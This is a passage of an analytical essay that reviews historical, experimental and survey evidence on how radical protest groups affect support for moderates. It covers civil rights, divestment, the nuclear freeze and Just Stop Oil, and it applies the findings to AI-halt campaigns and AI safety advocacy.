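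Voters may have reacted differently from donors. Chenoweth and Schock cite work by the political scientist Omar Wasow on thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s. Republicans won a higher share of the vote near violent protests, while frequent nonviolent protest was associated with more votes for Democrats. In national surveys, more people called law and order the country's main problem when there was more violent protest, and more named civil rights when there was more nonviolent protest. The same riots could therefore have led donors to give the Urban League a grant and voters to vote its allies out of Congress.

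### The fossil-fuel divestment campaign

In 2012 the writer Bill McKibben called the fossil-fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One", and his group 350.org began urging universities to sell their shares in it. Other campaigners had argued for limits on carbon without treating any one industry as the enemy. *The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017) reports that institutions with about $5.5 trillion in investments had joined the campaign by September 2017. By then, the campaign had had little effect on the finances of the big oil companies.

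Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (2019), asked instead whether the campaign had changed the public debate. They used software to analyse 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. They tracked mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment, then examined how the demand spread beyond the people who first made it and what happened to other issues in the debate.

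To measure how prominent an issue was, they treated the debate as a network. In a network of this kind, two issues have a link if the same articles mention both, and more shared articles make the link stronger. An issue scores highly if it has strong links to other issues that also score highly. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between issues *i* and *j*, the scores *c* satisfy

λ*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*c*ⱼ,

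where λ is the same number for every issue. A carbon tax would therefore gain if journalists started mentioning it in articles about divestment, and it would gain more if divestment was itself a central topic.

Until mid-2012, liberal issues, such as carbon taxes and clean energy subsidies, had moderate scores similar to those of conservative issues, and divestment was on the edge of the debate. The conservative position was mostly that no action was needed. Over the next year, divestment and the liberal issues rose together to dominate the network. They slumped from late 2014 to mid-2015 but stayed above their old level. The University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* reports that the liberal issues' scores rose by an average of 97 per cent, and the score for a carbon tax by 134 per cent.

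Financial writers also adapted McKibben's message by writing about "stranded assets", meaning oil and coal reserves that would lose their value if governments took climate change seriously. Schifeling and Hoffman, summarizing their own work in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, note that The Economist, Fortune, Bloomberg and the governor of the Bank of England took up these ideas. Naomi Klein's anti-capitalist book *This Changes Everything* had much less effect on the debate. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that investors could restate divestment in terms of financial risk but could not do the same with a call to get rid of capitalism.

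The scores measure attention, not support. An article attacking a carbon tax can raise the tax's score as much as one praising it. Other events may also explain the rise, since Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012 and President Obama announced a climate plan in June 2013. The idea of unburnable carbon was also older than the campaign. Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, had published a report on it in 2011, and McKibben used its figures in the article that launched his campaign. So a moderate idea helped create the radical demand, as well as the other way round.

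Even if the campaign did raise these issues, it may have done harm that word counts would not show. The Breakthrough Institute's *Climate of Extremes* warns that strategies like McKibben's could deepen political polarisation, set moderates against liberals, and alienate labour unions and business. Roberts adds that the study ends in 2015, a year before American politics changed abruptly, and that the United States was unusual among rich countries in having a major party that denied the problem.

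### Armed groups alongside peaceful campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock studied whether movements won, using a sample of 106 mainly nonviolent mass campaigns from 1900 to 2006, all with drastic aims. For each campaign, they recorded whether an armed group was active at the same time, either inside the movement or separately in the same country. They counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved all its stated aims within a year of its peak.

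| Armed group | Campaigns | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Any | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| Inside the movement | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Elsewhere in the country | 19 | 10 (53%) |

Campaigns with an armed group nearby succeeded about 14 percentage points less often than those without one, but the sample is small enough that this gap could easily be chance. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95 per cent range from 33 points lower to 4 points higher. The data are therefore consistent with a large harm or no effect, but a large benefit is unlikely. Campaigns seem to do worse when the armed group is inside the movement than when it is separate, though that difference was no longer reliable once the researchers controlled for factors such as population and level of democracy.

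The result for participation is clearer. In countries of the same size, campaigns with an armed group had about 50,000 participants, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without one. Larger campaigns were much more likely to win, so armed groups may hurt a campaign by making marches too dangerous for ordinary people to join. *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (Tompkins, 2015) found a similar pattern in a related dataset. Governments used more repression against campaigns with a radical flank, and fewer people turned out afterwards, but these campaigns didn't necessarily make less progress overall.

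Chenoweth and Schock also compared four campaigns in detail. One was the peaceful opposition to Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines, where communist guerrillas had been fighting since 1969. The guerrillas probably made the peaceful opposition more attractive to the Filipino elite and to American officials, who feared a communist victory. Marcos used the guerrillas to justify repression, but people could easily tell the two movements apart. The Catholic Church supported the peaceful movement and criticised the communists. Chenoweth and Schock judged that the guerrillas' good and bad effects on the peaceful movement roughly cancelled out.

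In Burma in 1988, the army used rebellions in the borderlands as an excuse to shoot unarmed protesters in the cities, and there was no sign that the rebels had won the protesters any new supporters. In South Africa, the African National Congress itself took up arms in the early 1960s, after years of nonviolent resistance. The government arrested the ANC's military leaders and crushed the movement, and civil resistance stopped.

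These three cases suggest that a clear separation protects moderates, but South Africa in the 1980s fits this pattern less well. The armed wing was part of the movement, yet the researchers judged its effect weakly positive because it raised morale and mostly avoided attacking white civilians. All four cases involved governments that were willing to shoot protesters, so we can learn little from them about lawful marches to the offices of AI companies.

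### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in 1980. She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the new missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. The two countries would stop together and check on each other, so this was a conditional pause, like the one Stop the AI Race demands.

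Her supporters organised petitions, town meetings, referendums and marches. Up to a million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The Senate rejected the idea later that year, and the two governments never adopted a freeze.

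The moderates in this case were arms controllers, the officials and experts who wanted negotiated limits on particular weapons. Many of them thought a freeze was too crude. They were making little progress when the campaign began to grow, because President Reagan had opposed the most recent arms treaty with the Soviet Union and was in no hurry to negotiate another.

Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argues that pressure from the freeze movement helped bring the Reagan administration into talks on long-range nuclear weapons, which opened in June 1982. If he is right, this was a positive flank effect, because the campaign helped arms controllers get the talks they had wanted all along, even though it did not win a freeze.

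Lawrence Wittner gives protesters more of the credit in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003). In November 1981, after huge demonstrations in Western Europe, Reagan offered to cancel new American medium-range missiles there if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his officials liked this "zero option" because they expected the Soviets to refuse. Mikhail Gorbachev later accepted the principle, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based medium-range missiles. Wittner also argues that Western peace activists influenced Gorbachev's thinking.

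Other historians and political scientists mostly explain the treaty without the freeze. Many credit Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, when the American movement was already in decline. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues that Reagan had begun to change course by January 1984, mainly because several events in late 1983 made him fear an accidental nuclear war. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), thinks Reagan had wanted for decades to get rid of nuclear weapons. Reagan's admirers often say that his military build-up forced the Soviets to negotiate. So the case that the freeze brought the two sides into talks in 1982 is stronger than the case that it produced the treaty five years later.

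Politicians also found ways to support a freeze without stopping new weapons. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed a freeze that would begin only once weapons were at equal and much lower levels. Reagan supported the proposal, which left room for new American missiles in the meantime. The House released money to test the MX, a new long-range missile, in the same month that it passed its freeze resolution. A member could vote for both and tell voters that he was for peace and for a strong defence. AI campaigners may run into the same problem if legislators endorse a pause that begins only once the United States has secured its lead.

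In October 1982, Reagan tried to discredit the nuclear freeze campaign by suggesting that people who wanted to weaken America were behind it. Most Americans kept telling pollsters that they supported a freeze. It probably helped that the demand applied equally to the Soviet Union, and that its supporters included churches and New England town meetings.

### Which came first?

In all of these cases, the radicals may be a result of the moderates' success or failure rather than its cause. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, describe how this could make radicals appear to help moderates when they didn't. If a moderate group is winning most of the public's attention and support, a rival that feels ignored might turn to extreme tactics as a last resort. A historian who later finds radicals and successful moderates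 in the same years might conclude that the radicals had helped.

Reverse causation can also make armed groups appear to reduce turnout when they don't. Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that small campaigns may be most likely to take up arms, to make up for their lack of numbers. In that case, the crowds were small before the armed groups appeared, so the armed groups did not halve them.

The nuclear freeze movement grew partly because moderates were failing. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), David Meyer argues that Reagan shut many arms control experts out of policymaking, and that some of them then endorsed and advised a popular movement they might otherwise have ignored. Arms controllers later regained some influence, but this may have been a normal recovery from an unusually bad period.

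Olzak and Ryo, in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, found that black civil rights organisations pursued a wider variety of goals and tactics when the movement had more resources, organisations and protests. A movement with more money can afford radical groups, so the rising incomes that Haines attributed to militancy might partly have caused it. Olzak and Ryo also found that a wider variety of tactics made the movement more likely to get the policies it wanted, which supports a milder version of Haines's view.

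One way around the problem is to find something that affects the outcome only through protest. In a later study, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, because rain kept people off the streets in some places and not in others, for reasons unrelated to local politics. He found that violent protest reduced the Democrats' share of the white vote that November. This method doesn't work for Haines's donors because they mostly gave to national organisations.

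The choice of cases also skews the evidence. People study civil rights and the freeze because both were large and famous, and movements seldom become famous if their radicals wreck them early on. Moderates who benefited from radicals also have more reason to tell good stories about them than moderates whose organisations collapsed because of them. According to The Conversation, Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, thanked God for the combative environmentalist David Brower because Brower made it easy for everyone else "to be reasonable".

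The sociologist William Gamson avoided relying on famous cases by drawing a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. Chenoweth and Schock report that he found less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones were working for the same interests. But 53 groups are too few to reveal a small effect. Jack Goldstone, who reanalysed the data, thought that political circumstances mattered more than anything about the groups.

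### How AI differs

The older movements needed crowds much more than AI campaigners do. A dictator depends on millions of people going to work and obeying the police, so a campaign against one loses much of its power if it loses half its marchers. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and they depend heavily on a fairly small number of skilled staff. Persuading a few hundred of them to refuse certain work could matter more than a large march, but a campaign that annoyed them could fail completely, whatever the public thought. Marches against AI have so far been small, so any effect they have on moderates probably comes through news coverage or the companies' staff.

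Many of the people whom AI moderates need to persuade are also technical experts. Divestment spread because investors could restate it as a financial risk. Engineers would similarly need to be able to restate a halt campaign's demand in technical terms, such as a specific test that a model should pass before a company trains a bigger one. PauseAI's concern about unsafe systems translates fairly easily into such tests, but Stop AI's claim that nobody can ever control a superhuman AI does not. That claim may influence engineers as little as Klein's book influenced financial journalists.

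Regulators may respond differently from either group. Grandy and Hiatt studied opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019. Where officials had a lot of freedom in applying the rules, the radical flank effect was stronger and businesses did worse, but where officials had little freedom, the effect reversed and businesses did better. Legislators writing the first AI laws have a lot of freedom, while an official checking whether a company has filed its incident reports has very little. Campaigners might therefore help moderates while a law is being written, but not once it is in force.

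The biggest difference is that many AI moderates work for the companies the campaigners want to stop, whereas the NAACP's lawyers did not work for segregated school boards. A safety researcher at a frontier developer depends on the company for pay, computing power and access to models, and Haines's measure of outside income would miss this support. If campaigners make the company look disreputable, the researcher may share the blame. If they frighten its managers, she may get a bigger budget because the managers see her as protection, or lose her job because they see her as a sympathiser. The arms controllers whom Reagan had shut out had little left to lose by supporting the freeze, but a company researcher who supports a halt has more to lose because she is asking her own employer to stop.

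## What controlled experiments show

Psychologists can test on a small scale how radicals affect views of other groups, whereas historians can't rerun the civil rights movement without its radicals. They describe two protest groups, usually invented, and randomly choose which participants will read that one of the groups is radical. Then they ask all the participants about the other group. Because the choice is random, if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the radicals must be the reason. This establishes cause and effect, but only for people reading a few paragraphs on a screen.

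### Changing demands and tactics separately

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants first read about one of four versions of a flank group, which had either a moderate or a radical demand and used either moderate or radical tactics. After answering questions about that group, they read a description of a moderate group, which was the same for everyone, and answered the same questions about it.

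In the animal rights experiment, the flank group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to people eating or using animal products, depending on the version. Its moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins. When its tactics were radical, its activists blocked traffic, stopped people from entering meat producers' offices and threw animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and some advocated violence against farmers. The separate moderate group held demonstrations, with singing and speeches, to tell the public how farms treat animals.

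The flank group in the climate experiment wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Its radical tactics were to damage fossil-fuel companies' property and throw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The moderates lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan before collecting the data, and registered predictions in both directions.

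Average support for the moderates came out as follows:

| Flank group's demand and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Taking both kinds of demand together, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate experiment. To compare the two scales, we can divide each rise by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary:

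(5.25 − 5.01) / 1.70 ≈ 0.14

(73.15 − 69.31) / 27.8 ≈ 0.14

The effect is small. If we picked one person at random from those who read about radical tactics and one from those who read about moderate tactics, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if tactics made no difference.

People also became slightly more willing to sign the climate moderates' petition or go to one of their events. Republicans, Democrats and independents all reacted in much the same way, although Simpson and colleagues had thought Republicans might use the radicals as an excuse to condemn the moderates.

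Radical demands barely changed support for the moderates. The p-values were 0.717 for animal rights and 0.707 for climate, so if demands had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about seven times in ten.

The one exception was in the animal rights experiment, where a radical demand made people identify more with the moderates, meaning that they felt closer and more similar to them (p = 0.011). It also made people think that others supported the moderates more (p = 0.002). Neither result appeared in the climate experiment. The flank group's name may have contributed, because it changed along with the demand, from Americans Against Animal Cruelty to No Animals for Food. Simpson and colleagues thought this unlikely, but used a single name in the climate experiment.

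They suspect that a group's tactics matter more than its agenda because a group can write its agenda to make a good impression, so people judge it more by what it has actually done, such as breaking a window.

### Do demands really matter less?

The comparison between demands and tactics wasn't quite fair, because the radical tactics were more extreme than the radical demands. Participants in the climate experiment rated how radical the flank group's tactics and agenda were on a 100-point scale. Switching to radical tactics raised the tactics rating by 46 points, from 26 to 72, while switching to a radical demand raised the agenda rating by only 26 points, from 40 to 66.

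If demands worked just as well as tactics, point for point, the radical demand should have raised support for the moderates by about 2 points. Support actually rose by about half a point, with a rough 95 per cent range from a 2-point fall to a 3-point rise. So the experiment doesn't rule out that demands and tactics work equally well, and neither do the animal rights results.

In the experiments, throwing stones produced a contrast effect, but asking for an end to fossil fuels within a year did not produce a detectable one. Nobody knows whether a campaign demand that people find even more extreme would help moderates.

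### What radicals lose

Radical tactics and radical demands both made the flank group much less popular. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. The radical demand cut support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, so a campaign with moderate tactics can still be unpopular because of what it asks for.

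*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how extreme protest affects public support for movements, including those for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump. Participants gave less support to movements whose actions seemed harmful or highly disruptive, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself, largely regardless of their earlier views on it. The researchers think that people see extreme actions as immoral, feel less emotional connection to the activists and then identify with them less. The same actions can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions, which creates the dilemma in the title.

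The damage to the cause matters more to moderates than the damage to the radicals, because a safety organisation could become more popular while the law it wants becomes less so. Here the experiments disagree:

- Simpson and colleagues found no fall in support for climate policies, or in willingness to eat less meat, among people who read about radical tactics.
- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment on 8,001 French citizens, who read about a march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme actions reduced support for the group and for climate policies, and a more moderate group gained nothing.
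- According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), experiments on Australian students and British adults found that disruptive protesters lost support but did no detectable harm to the wider climate movement.

In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, every participant read about a moderate group as well as the flank group, which may have reminded them that many reasonable people cared about the issue. If so, moderates may need to speak publicly at the same time as the radicals to protect their cause.

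### Why people warm to moderates

Simpson and colleagues propose a three-step explanation. People who have just read about stone-throwing see the moderates as less radical, so they identify with them more and therefore support them more. The first two changes did occur. In the climate experiment, ratings of how radical the moderates' tactics were fell from 19.14 to 14.94 out of 100, and identification with the moderates rose from 53.78 to 59.02.

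That doesn't prove that each step caused the next. A simplified version of the researchers' model, with identification as the only step in between, looks like this:

identification = *a* × radical tactics + other influences

support = *b* × identification + *c* × radical tactics + other influences

The part of the effect that runs through identification is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the effect of reading about radical tactics on identification with the moderates, and *b* is the effect of that identification on support for them. The researchers randomly assigned who read about radical tactics, so the estimate of *a* is trustworthy. They didn't assign identification, so the estimate of *b* could be misleading. People may say they have a lot in common with a group because they already support it. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though they cite earlier research in which identification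 influenced support more strongly than support influenced identification.

The researchers also measured how much people thought others supported the moderates. Radical tactics increased this perceived support. After the researchers controlled for it, the remaining effect of radical tactics on people's own support for the moderates was negative. They interpreted this as a sign that the moderates lost some support by association with the radicals but gained more by contrast with them.

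### Trying it again

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), working at other universities, tested nearly the same idea in *The Radical Flank* before Simpson and colleagues had published. They wrote fake newspaper articles about a main group and a flank, and changed only the groups' tactics. In some versions both groups were peaceful, in others both were violent, and in the rest only the flank was violent. To measure the effect on moderates, they compared opinions of the peaceful main group when the flank was peaceful and when it was violent.

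A British study with 485 participants was about a university that had cut back on sustainable food at its events. The peaceful group demonstrated and emailed students. The violent flank harassed people who wouldn't sign its petition, and a security guard was hurt at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful group was 4.12 on a seven-point scale when it was paired with the violent flank, compared with 3.36 when it was paired with a peaceful one.

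The American study, with 455 participants, was about fracking in a county in Utah. This time the violent flank rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed equipment. Support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could easily be due to chance. The contrast hurt the violent group more. Its support was 1.91 when presented beside the peaceful group, compared with 2.70 beside another violent group.

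The table compares the effects on support for moderates, in standard deviations. The ranges are rough calculations from the published figures.

| Experiment | People compared | Effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
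| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.38 |

The American result is very close to that of Simpson and colleagues, but the British result differs from both. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 requires about 1,600 people in two equal groups, so a comparison of 305 people would usually miss an effect of that size.

Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03, p = 0.86). The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.50 but far too small to detect one of 0.14. The range around his result is roughly −0.32 to 0.38, which is evidence against the large British effect, at least among Americans, but not against a small one. Kane published the replication himself, and many participants picked only one answer on comprehension questions that had two correct ones.

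Dasch and colleagues suspected that moderates gain mainly among people who already sympathise with the cause. In the American study, participants with strong environmental concerns gave the peaceful group about half a point more support when the other group was violent, while those with weak concerns showed no difference. But the gap between these two reactions was not statistically significant (p = 0.107), so sympathy may matter less than it seems to. The researchers couldn't test the idea properly in Britain because nearly all of their participants there were sympathetic, which may also help explain why the British effect was so large.

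They suggest another possible reason for the difference between the studies. The American article said that the two groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. Readers may find it easier to blame moderates for what their former colleagues do. Elmore's account of throwing out the founders of Stop AI describes a similar split, so it might protect PauseAI less than she hopes.

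Neither study supports the idea that people favour moderates because they look less extreme by comparison. American participants rated the peaceful group as equally extreme whichever group it was paired with. British participants rated it as slightly more extreme when it was paired with the violent flank, yet their support for it still rose. People may be relieved to find a group they can back without condoning violence.

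### Blockades, and moderates who speak up

The radical tactics in most of these experiments were violence or property damage. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) tested road blockades, which are closer to what Stop AI does, in Germany. Its 1,698 participants read about a climate protest in Berlin. In one version, the protesters gathered in a park beside the Ministry of Transport. In another, they blocked the street next to it, and in a third, angry drivers attacked them during the blockade.

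On an 11-point scale, support for the protesters' actions averaged 8.0 for the park and 5.9 for the blockade. It was 5.6 when drivers attacked, so violence against the protesters won them no extra sympathy. Support for their demands stayed the same throughout. Feelings about Fridays for Future, the more moderate school-strike movement, didn't change either, so the protesters neither improved its image by contrast nor damaged it by association.

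One reason may be that Germans had already heard a great deal about climate protesters. Nearly a quarter of the people who read about the demonstration in the park later said, wrongly, that the protesters had blocked the street. A short article probably couldn't do much to change such a firm impression. The participants were also volunteers recruited through social media and old email lists, and they were more likely to be male and left-wing than Germans in general.

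Radicals' effect on support for moderates may depend on what the moderates say about them. *They're going too far* reports a preregistered experiment on 1,407 Austrian adults that used a translated version of Simpson and colleagues' climate material, but had the moderates either endorse the radical group's actions or distance themselves from them. Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about half a standard deviation when the moderates distanced themselves, but made no reliable difference when they endorsed the radicals. Participants saw the moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more, which fits Simpson and colleagues' explanation better than Dasch and colleagues' results do.

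Moderates who criticized a peaceful flank group gained no support and seemed a little less warm. An evaluator who wants public sympathy might therefore gain from condemning sabotage at an AI company, but not from criticizing a PauseAI march.

A review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radicals can either strengthen or weaken moderates and seldom leave them unaffected. Many of the studies they reviewed found benefits, but violence tended to do harm. The experiments, in which moderates did best beside violent groups, seem to contradict this, but the violence in them appeared only in fake articles, so it couldn't lead to a police crackdown, frighten people away from the next march or bring weeks of television coverage blaming the moderates.

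### What this means for AI campaigns

Of the combinations tested by Simpson and colleagues, PauseAI's lawful marches for a global halt most closely resemble a radical demand pursued with moderate tactics. Neither experiment found a reliable gain for moderates from that combination. Support for the moderates was 0.22 points higher in the animal rights experiment and 1.75 points higher in the climate experiment than when the flank group had both moderate demands and moderate tactics. Pooling the two experiments, and assuming the four versions had equal numbers of readers, gives a rise of about 0.09 standard deviations, with a range from −0.02 to 0.19. A small benefit is possible and a large loss of support looks unlikely, at least in the conditions of these experiments.

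Stop AI resembles the flank groups with a radical demand and radical tactics, though its tactics are milder than throwing stones. In the animal rights experiment, switching to radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the flank's demand was moderate but by only 0.05 when it was radical. The climate results differed in the same direction. Both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.064 and p = 0.366), but they give no reason to think that Stop AI's barricades help moderates more because its demands are also extreme. The German and French experiments, which tested nonviolent blockades and occupations, found no benefit for moderates.

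A halt to AI development might also seem less radical than the demands in the experiments. Giving up meat or petrol would change most people's lives immediately, whereas a halt would let them keep using the AI systems they already have. Stop AI's plan to destroy existing models is closer to the demands in the experiments, because it would take those systems away.

Several features of the experiments probably made a benefit to moderates easier to find:

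- Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Simpson and colleagues say this favours contrast, and that with a longer gap people might mix up the groups and judge them alike.
- No company lobbyist or hostile politician told participants that the two groups were really the same, as opponents of AI laws have done.
- Every article described the moderates clearly. Social Change Lab, which surveyed people before and after a real road-blocking campaign, thinks the effect may work best in large movements whose factions are easy to tell apart. AI safety is small, and many people have never heard of any of its factions.

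The moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments were activists who held demonstrations, so it was natural to compare them with other activists. Many AI moderates aren't activists. A voter may not think of a model tester and a protester as two versions of the same thing, and then neither contrast nor association with the protester would change her view of the tester much. The participants were also members of the public, not committee staff, company managers or machine learning researchers.

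### How to test it on AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether a campaign to halt AI changes support for moderate AI safety work. Simpson and colleagues' design could test this with a few changes.

The moderates could be an invented nonprofit that tests AI models and supports a law on reporting safety incidents. Before reading about it, participants would read about a flank group that wanted a similar reporting law, a conditional pause or a permanent ban, and that either marched lawfully or barricaded a company's entrance. To compare demands and tactics more fairly, the experimenters should pretest the descriptions and adjust them until people find the permanent ban about as extreme as the barricade.

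Experiments should have some participants read about the nonprofit alone. Simpson and colleagues always included a flank group, so they could compare a radical flank group with a moderate one, but not with having no flank group. That comparison matters because, without PauseAI, there might be no other campaign in its place. If reading about a ban campaign raised support for the reporting law no more than reading about another group that wanted reporting, and both raised it above the level for the nonprofit alone, the likely cause would be hearing about the dangers of AI at all. Campaigners could then get the same benefit without demanding a halt.

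The experiment should also include conditions that are less favorable to the moderates. Half of the participants could judge the nonprofit a week after reading about the flank group. Some could read a statement from a technology lobbyist who calls all AI safety groups enemies of progress, and others could read a statement in which the nonprofit disagrees with the flank group. If the contrast effect persisted despite the delay and the lobbyist's statement, moderates could rely on it with much more confidence.

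Participants should rate their support for the nonprofit and for the law separately, since one can rise without the other. Giving each participant a small sum to keep or donate to the nonprofit would also help, because people can state support on a questionnaire without giving anything up. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) has already used real donations in experiments on climate activists.

The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. Detecting an effect of 0.14 in a single comparison takes about 1,600 people. Testing whether a lobbyist's statement changes the effect by that amount takes about 6,400, because it requires comparing two differences, each with its own error. A survey company could recruit that many members of the public, but machine learning researchers are much harder to find. Experimenters would probably have to ask each researcher to judge several groups and laws, and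 accept that they might miss a small effect.

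## What surveys show about protests and about AI

People in the experiments spent a few minutes reading about protesters. In real life, people also hear from angry drivers, newspaper columnists and ministers, often for weeks. Surveys taken around a real protest can pick up the combined effect. But researchers don't randomly assign who hears about the protest, so it's harder to tell why opinions changed.

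### The motorway protests

For five days in November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil held up traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it, often only one or two to a gantry. The group wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden surveyed the same people before and after the protests for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Simpson had also led the experiments on animal rights and climate groups.

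According to Social Change Lab's early account of the study, the researchers knew about the protests early enough to question people before they began. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 British adults on 4 November and reached 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. It asked how much they had heard about Just Stop Oil and what they thought of Friends of the Earth, a much older environmental group, which the study used as its moderate group.

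| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 |

All four averages rose, but anything in the news that fortnight could have raised them. The researchers therefore compared respondents and found that those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most had also warmed most to Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness was associated with an extra 0.09 points of support for Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and 0.14 points of identification with it (p = 0.004).

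Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so even if the whole link was cause and effect, the protests would have raised average support for Friends of the Earth by about

0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points,

or a third of the 0.06-point rise. Social Change Lab's headline figure is much more impressive: the share of people supporting Friends of the Earth went up by 2.6 percentage points, equivalent to 1.75 million people. But that figure counts the whole rise, whatever caused it.

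The link might not be causal. The COP27 climate summit ran from 6 to 18 November, so people who followed the news more closely than usual then would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change. Social Change Lab replies that this should also have made them keener on climate policies, but people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew became, if anything, slightly less keen (−0.05, p = 0.19). The reply is good but not conclusive, because the summit coverage could have made someone like environmental charities more without changing their mind about oil licences. The cause could also run the other way, if people who were already warming to environmental groups paid more attention to Just Stop Oil.

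Respondents answered questions about the two groups one after the other, which Social Change Lab accepts could have made the difference between them look starker. Taking part in the first survey may also have led some people to follow the protests more closely.

The results on climate policies are also hard to interpret because the questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, covered both a national programme of home insulation and an end to new oil and gas licences, which was Just Stop Oil's own demand. An AI survey designed the same way would average support for a reporting law with support for a halt, so it couldn't show whether a halt campaign had increased support for the law.

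Social Change Lab also found signs of polarisation. As awareness of Just Stop Oil grew, support for climate policies tended to fall among people who had felt distant from Friends of the Earth and to rise among those who had felt close to it. This pattern over the two-week study could easily have been chance (p = 0.14).

### Three years of Just Stop Oil

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, looked at the group's whole campaign, from 2022 to 2025, and found no visible effect on public concern about climate change, which stayed high throughout. They say there is very little survey support for a positive flank effect, and they consider the group's effect on the wider climate movement uncertain. Two of the three researchers had belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience.

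In July 2023 the researchers surveyed 250 people, who weren't a representative sample. Of these, 83 per cent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Many newspaper articles covered the disruption and the trials, and only about 14 per cent of articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. If the protests made Friends of the Earth look better by contrast, the contrast was probably with Just Stop Oil's tactics, since so few people knew its demand. PauseAI's marches might not produce that contrast, because there is little to object to in its tactics.

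Just Stop Oil's opponents also tried to use the group against moderates. The Labour Party, then in opposition, shared its aim of banning new oil and gas licences, and the Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". In May 2023 more people supported a ban than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. Most of the change was among Conservative voters.

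Berglund and colleagues doubt that Just Stop Oil caused this shift, because so few people knew its demand. They think it more likely that Conservative voters listened to the government, which was also arguing that Britain needed its own oil and gas after Russia invaded Ukraine. However, ministers could make Labour look extreme by linking it to an unpopular group even if voters didn't know what the group wanted. The polls can't separate the effect of that attack from the effect of the argument about Russia. But by February 2025 supporters of a ban outnumbered opponents again, and Labour, by then in government, kept its policy.

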